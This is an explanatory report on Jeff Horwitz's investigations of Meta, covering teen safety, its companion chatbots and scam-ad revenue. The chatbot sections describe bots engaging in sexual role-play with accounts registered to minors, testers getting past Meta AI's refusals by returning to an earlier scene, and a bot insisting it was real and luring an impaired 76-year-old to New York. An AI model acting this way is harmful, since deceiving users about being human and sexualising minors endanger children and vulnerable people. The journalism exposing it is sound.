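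The reporting also supported the argument of *Broken Code*. Company documents showed that Meta broadly barred safety staff from making changes that would measurably reduce the number of daily users. Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy, said a safety review before the launch of Reels had recommended that Meta either improve its detection or not recommend videos of children. She said Meta did neither at the time. A Meta vice president replied that the company had tested Reels for nearly a year with strong safety controls.

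On December 1, Horwitz and Blunt reported that the problem extended to Facebook's groups. In the story, which To Vima republished as *Meta Is Struggling to Boot Pedophiles Off Facebook and Instagram*, they describe flagging many groups through Facebook's ordinary reporting system, which often classified them as acceptable. Meta removed specific groups only after the Journal raised them with its press office. Meta's task force had visited moderators in Mumbai and found that they lacked adequate training and sometimes saw blank screens instead of the material they were supposed to review.

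Meta's *Our Work To Fight Online Predators* (2023), published the same day, described new limits on contact between suspicious adults. In a later update, Meta said it had disabled more than 2.6 million accounts between August and December for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. That is about 520,000 a month, not much more than the 490,000 it had reported taking down for child-safety violations in January, before the task force existed. The counts also don't show how much material remained. In September, Stanford's researchers had credited Meta with some progress but found the network still active.

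The series won Horwitz and Blunt the 2024 Loeb Award for beat reporting, which they shared with a Reuters team that had covered Elon Musk's companies, according to UCLA Anderson (2024).

### Arturo Bejar

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a consultant in 2019, after strangers sexually harassed his teenage daughter on Instagram and the company did nothing about her reports. *Broken Code* begins with his return. In the first chapter, reprinted in *FROM THE PAGE* (Rowe, 2023), Bejar discovers that Facebook has replaced the reporting system his team designed. Users now had to click through a series of screens, and pressing the bright blue "done" button on the last one filed their complaint away without sending it to a moderator.

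A team had redesigned the system to reduce the number of completed reports, and a manager later conceded in a memo that it might have gone too far. Meta said it had been trying to improve the quality of reports, not to suppress them.

Bejar then helped create a survey that asked about 238,000 Instagram users about their experiences over the previous seven days. Among those under 16, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, according to The Record. The survey also found that 26% had seen hostility toward someone over race, religion or identity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*. Teenagers decided for themselves what counted as an unwanted advance, so the survey doesn't show how many of the advances broke Meta's rules. But Meta's usual statistics, which counted views of prohibited posts, missed much of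 what happened in private messages.

Horwitz (2023) reported in *His job was to make Instagram safe for teens* that Bejar sent his concerns to Zuckerberg in 2021 and got no reply. The Journal published Bejar's account on November 2, 2023, and Bejar testified before a Senate subcommittee five days later. He called some of Meta's new safety features "kind of a placebo," according to Michigan Public (2023). Horwitz's book came out the following week, but he told Hendrix that the timing was a coincidence and that the Journal was "just very slow."

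### Testing the companion chatbots

In April 2025, Horwitz reported on the AI chatbots that Meta was adding to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Employees had warned that the bots would engage in sexual role-play with children, and that adults could do the same with bots that posed as minors. The Journal checked these warnings in hundreds of conversations over several months, according to its article *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Testers used adult accounts and accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and in some conversations they told the bot that they were underage. They tried Meta AI, the company's main assistant, and characters that users had created.

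Both kinds of bot took part in sexual role-play with supposed minors and sometimes escalated it, even in the voices of celebrities whom Meta had promised to protect from such use. Meta AI often refused or changed the subject at first, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. An employee had written in an internal note about the same weakness, warning that a few prompts were enough even if the user claimed to be 13.

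People familiar with the matter traced the problem to a 2023 hacking conference, where Meta's chatbot proved harder to provoke than its rivals but also duller. Zuckerberg complained that the team was being too cautious, they said, and Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. He later approved a proposal to keep registered teenagers away from user-created bots, but only after staff had campaigned for it for a long time. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

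Meta called the use the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." It still stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and sharply restricted explicit conversations in celebrity voices. Nusca (2025) noted in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they’re happy to make things* that the company had not denied the bots' behavior.

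Meta's objection is stronger here than it was against the Reels tests. A tester who follows some accounts and then watches has little influence over what Instagram recommends next, but in a conversation every message affects the reply. The Journal's testers were looking for failures and sometimes pressed on after a refusal, so their conversations can't be used to estimate how often real teenagers had such exchanges. Only Meta could have estimated that, from its own records.

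The tests can still show whether the safeguards worked. Meta had told parents that the bots were appropriate for all ages, and a few clear failures on accounts registered to 13-year-olds are enough to disprove that. Some evidence also suggested that the tests were fairly close to ordinary use. Employees said that people mostly used the AI characters for companionship, often with romantic overtones, despite Meta's efforts to interest them in homework and vacation planning.

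Within days, senators wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "appalled" by the report (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). On May 27, state attorneys general cited Horwitz's story in their own letter to Meta. Shortly afterward, he left for Reuters, where he obtained the company's written rules for its chatbots.

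## What has he reported since he joined Reuters in 2025?

Since joining Reuters, Horwitz has reported mainly on the rules Meta wrote for its AI chatbots and on the money it earned from fraudulent advertising. Both investigations drew on internal documents.

*Reuters hires WSJ's Horwitz* (Roush, 2025) reproduces the staff note announcing his appointment on June 3, 2025. Horwitz would fill the new post of technology investigations reporter, working from the San Francisco area. He would investigate the most powerful technology companies, including their influence on politics and finance.

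That August, he told Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that moving to Reuters had been a great opportunity to change his beat after six years of covering Meta, but that he had "so far completely failed to take it." He had started the chatbot project at the Journal and finished it at Reuters.

### The rules for Meta's chatbots

On August 14, 2025, Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." Staff and contractors who trained the company's chatbots used it to decide which answers were acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

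These rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The sample answers included romantic role-play with a minor and admiring remarks about the body of an eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The rules also allowed Meta AI to make false statements. It could write an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue. An exception to the ban on hate speech let it argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could not give firm medical advice with words such as "I recommend," but it could tell someone that healing crystals were a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer.

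The standards set out when a trainer should step in, not which answers Meta wanted. According to the document, an acceptable answer might be neither "ideal" nor "preferable." The standards also did not show how often the bots gave such answers.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Horwitz sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta left other passages that Horwitz had asked about unchanged and would not give him the revised document.

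The passages seem unlikely to be a drafting error, since they set out a general rule with sample answers and a written explanation. Still, a department can approve 200 pages without anyone senior reading every example. In April, Meta had called the Journal's chatbot tests manufactured. Whoever was at fault, the document undercut that objection by showing that Meta's own trainers had instructions to accept the behavior the testers had provoked.

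### An invitation to New York

Horwitz published a second story the same day, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke at 68 and had recently been getting lost in his own neighborhood. He exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie," a variant of a character that Meta had developed with the influencer Kendall Jenner. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to its apartment in New York and gave him an address.

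His family spent a day trying to keep him at home and called the police, but he left on the evening of March 25, 2025. He fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later, according to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025). His family learned who he had meant to visit only after the fall.

Wongbandue's family gave Horwitz the transcripts, which show that the chatbot invited him to meet and that he had told it about his stroke and his confusion. No one can know whether he would have fallen on some other outing, and Horwitz told Hendrix that there was "a lot of bad luck" in the death. But Meta's standards put no limits on chatbots claiming to be human or proposing a meeting, so the chatbot had not broken the rules by doing either. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell people they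 were real.

### Celebrity bots and an invented teenager

Later that month Horwitz reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and faces of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without their permission. During several weeks of testing by Reuters, the bots often insisted that they were the real stars and made sexual advances, and some produced intimate images on request, according to KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*.

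Users had made many of these characters, including some based on child actors, with a Meta tool. But a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three herself. Stone said the product leader had created her bots for product testing. But people had interacted with her bots, including some that did not imitate celebrities, more than 10 million times, according to the counts displayed on them.

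Stone said Meta's tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any pictures of the children, and blamed poor enforcement. He said the celebrity characters were acceptable if they were labeled as parodies, but Reuters found some without a label. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story appeared. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the bots would qualify for the exceptions to California's law against using a person's likeness for profit. Reuters found that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, would also generate images of celebrities in their underwear.

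According to *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations* (Ax, 2026), Horwitz also registered an account for an invented 14-year-old to show what romantic role-play by Meta's bots meant for minors. His test had the same limits as the Journal's.

### Official reactions and a disputed headline

Meta knew the story about its guidelines was coming and removed the passages on children shortly before publication. The story led to a Senate investigation, and 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies not to sexualize children. Senator Edward Markey cited Horwitz's article in a letter to Meta, but incorrectly complained that the company had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public.

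In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their children's private chats with AI characters from early 2026, but not chats with Meta AI (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). Meta later shut off teenagers' access to the characters altogether, The Decoder reported.

In January 2026 Horwitz reported that Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on "sex-talking chatbots for minors." Stone replied that the story contradicted its own headline, because it cited a document in which Zuckerberg favored blocking "explicit" conversations with young people. His posts appear in Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026). Stone had a point about the headline, since most readers would take "sex-talking" to mean explicit. But Zuckerberg could have favored blocking explicit talk and still rejected broader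 limits on romance, so the document does not refute the claim that he overruled staff who wanted more protection.

### How Meta profited from scam advertising

Horwitz next investigated Meta's advertising, which pays for nearly everything else the company does. He obtained documents that its finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written between 2021 and 2025. His story of November 6, 2025, which Gulf Times carried as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, began with Meta's projection in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion.

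According to another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads. That figure covers only scam ads with clear signs of fraud, such as a false claim to represent a well-known brand. The $16 billion also includes ads for illegal online casinos, banned medical products and, presumably, less obvious scams. Staff estimated that Meta's platforms showed the higher-risk ads 15 billion times a day. That is roughly five times a day for each of Meta's approximately three billion users.

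Three parts of Meta's advertising system helped to produce this result:

- Automated systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and Meta banned only those it rated at least 95% certain.
- Suspects below that mark could keep advertising, but from 2024 they had to pay more to win the auctions in which advertisers compete for space. Meta called these higher prices "penalty bids."
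- The personalization system chose ads according to what people had clicked on before, so someone who clicked on a scam ad was likely to see more of them.

An advertiser that Meta considered 90% likely to be a fraudster could therefore keep running ads by paying more for them, and those ads would tend to reach people who had already fallen for similar scams.

One argument for a high threshold is that, if Meta's estimates are accurate, one in ten advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent is honest, and a ban could ruin a small company. Higher prices also make fraud less profitable. Stone said that in tests the penalty bids reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's total ad revenue, which counts against the suspicion that Meta introduced them to make money. Still, the higher prices offset part of what Meta lost by selling fewer scam ads, and the company kept taking payment from advertisers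 it thought were probably criminals.

The documents about costs are more damaging. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," its manager wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager seems to have understood it as one.

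Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. One document noted that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

Enforcement was lenient in other ways too. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. One employee circulated a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer," the advertiser with the most user complaints. Horwitz checked five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters pointed them out.

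Scams that involve no paid advertising were an even larger problem by Meta's count, at 22 billion attempts a day. Staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudsters' messages. Horwitz gave the example of a Canadian air force recruiter whose Facebook account a hacker took over to promote cryptocurrency. She estimated that she and her friends reported it more than 100 times. One former army colleague, who thought he was dealing with a trusted friend, lost about C$40,000 before Meta took the account offline.

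Stone said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

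The $16 billion estimate may well be too high and is best read as what Meta's staff believed at the time, but they trusted it enough to base targets on it. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives planned to cut the share of revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027. The 134 million removals cannot be compared with the 15 billion daily views, because Meta may show a single ad thousands of times before removing it.

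### Chinese advertisers and the regulators

Horwitz then worked with Engen Tham, a Reuters correspondent covering China, to find out where many of the ads came from. In December 2025 they published a story that LexisNexis carried as *Meta tolerates rampant ad fraud from China to safeguard billions in revenue*. China bans its citizens from using Meta's social media but lets Chinese companies advertise there to foreigners. This advertising brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of that revenue, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to the story as quoted in Pixel Envy's post of the same title.

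Meta set up a team that cut the problem ads from China by about half. After Zuckerberg weighed in, the company disbanded the team and dropped other measures, according to the project summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Meta's Secrets to Success*. The summary does not state that Zuckerberg ordered the team's closure. The team's results show that Meta knew how to reduce this kind of fraud substantially. Rob Leathern, who ran the company's business integrity operations until 2019, saw a stark conflict between revenue and harm to consumers (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*).

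Horwitz tested the controls himself by buying ads for bogus get-rich-quick schemes. Reuters ran scam ads through one of Meta's Chinese advertising partners, according to Indicator's *Supercharge your skills for 2026*. The ads showed that an outsider could still do what the documents described. Horwitz later explained the experiment on a podcast hosted by Mantzarlis and Silverman, who specialize in digital deception.

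On December 31, Horwitz reported how Meta dealt with governments that wanted tighter controls. Japanese regulators were angry about fake investments and celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared they would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Verification would probably have reduced fraud, but it would also have cost Meta revenue.

Meta responded by removing many offending ads. It also tried to make the remaining ones less "discoverable" to regulators searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads, according to Carrier Management (2025). Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports that the company then turned its approach into a "global playbook" for stalling verification rules elsewhere. Users in Japan presumably saw fewer scams, but regulators can't judge how much fraud remains from search results that the company has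 cleaned up.

### The Pulitzer Prize

On May 4, 2026, Horwitz and Tham won the $15,000 Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* praises their "inventive and revelatory reporting" on Meta's willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and manipulation by AI. The winning work included stories on the chatbot guidelines, Wongbandue's death, the scam ads, the Chinese advertisers and the playbook.

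Horwitz joined Reuters hoping to change his beat, but less than a year later he won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for his work on the same beat. The Pulitzer board had last awarded a prize in that category in 2006. It revived the category because it felt that breaking news and investigative projects were crowding beat reporting out of the local and national prizes, according to Poynter (2026). The finalists were Hamed Aleaziz of the New York Times and Nick Miroff of the Atlantic.

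### Lawsuits and Meta's later measures

In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam advertising. On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to do so. In *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, Horwitz and Paul (2026) reported that the state wants civil penalties, restitution for consumers, the surrender of Meta's profits from the ads and a court order to address the problem.

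The state's complaint cites the Reuters investigation, and *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, repeats the investigation's main figures but goes further. The office treats the 10% share as a fact that Meta knew, whereas Horwitz had reported a projection that Meta disputes. It alleges that Meta intentionally used personal data to help advertisers reach vulnerable people. The documents Horwitz described show that personalization had this effect and that staff knew it, but intent is harder to prove. The office also alleges that Meta helped create the ads, which could matter in court because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them.

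Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it would fight it. Stone accused the attorney general, Peter Neronha, of refusing to discuss the company's protections and of hiring an out-of-state law firm to "concoct a lawsuit." He said Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year, expanded its checks on advertisers and introduced warnings about suspicious friend requests on Facebook and risky device links on WhatsApp.

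Meta has faced larger bills in cases that were not about scam ads. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly all the states, which had claimed that it designed its platforms to addict children. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data.

That fall Meta also publicized an operation against scam networks in West Africa, which it had joined with 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries (*Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown*, 2026). On December 4, Meta (2026) announced that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, in which criminals obtain sexual images of someone and demand money. Neither effort shows how much Meta still earns from fraudulent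 advertisers.

### His views on AI and on Meta

In his 2025 interview with Hendrix, Horwitz was most interested in how the rules should differ when a company's own system produces the content. An adult who spoke romantically to a child on Facebook would plainly break the rules, yet Meta had allowed its chatbots to do so. Meta was stricter with its AI on some celebrity images, which users could post but Meta AI was not supposed to generate. He thought a company could no longer say it was "just a platform" when its own chatbot had written the words.

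Horwitz did not claim to know what the rules should be, but he was uncomfortable that there were hardly any. He expected people to form relationships with chatbots first and society to decide afterward which relationships were healthy. Several states were starting to require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Wongbandue's family wanted at least that disclosure, and Horwitz suggested that a bot should answer "Absolutely not" by default when someone asks whether it is real.

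He found the technology itself "extremely compelling" and said that chatting with a bot was better than texting with most people. He was less sure how companies would make much money from digital companions. He also pointed out that people have to seek out Replika or Character.AI and open an account, while Meta puts its companions in inboxes that people already use.

On a BBC podcast on September 30, 2026, shortly before *The Social Reckoning* opened, Horwitz said that years of misinformation, scandals over teenagers' safety and cheap AI video had not driven away Meta's users or advertisers, even though people thought badly of the company, according to Rijo (2026), in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*. As in *Broken Code*, he argued that Meta had consistently chosen growth over healthier products. His own reporting supports this as the usual pattern but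 not as a strict rule, since by Stone's account the penalty bids cost Meta some revenue and the company kept them.
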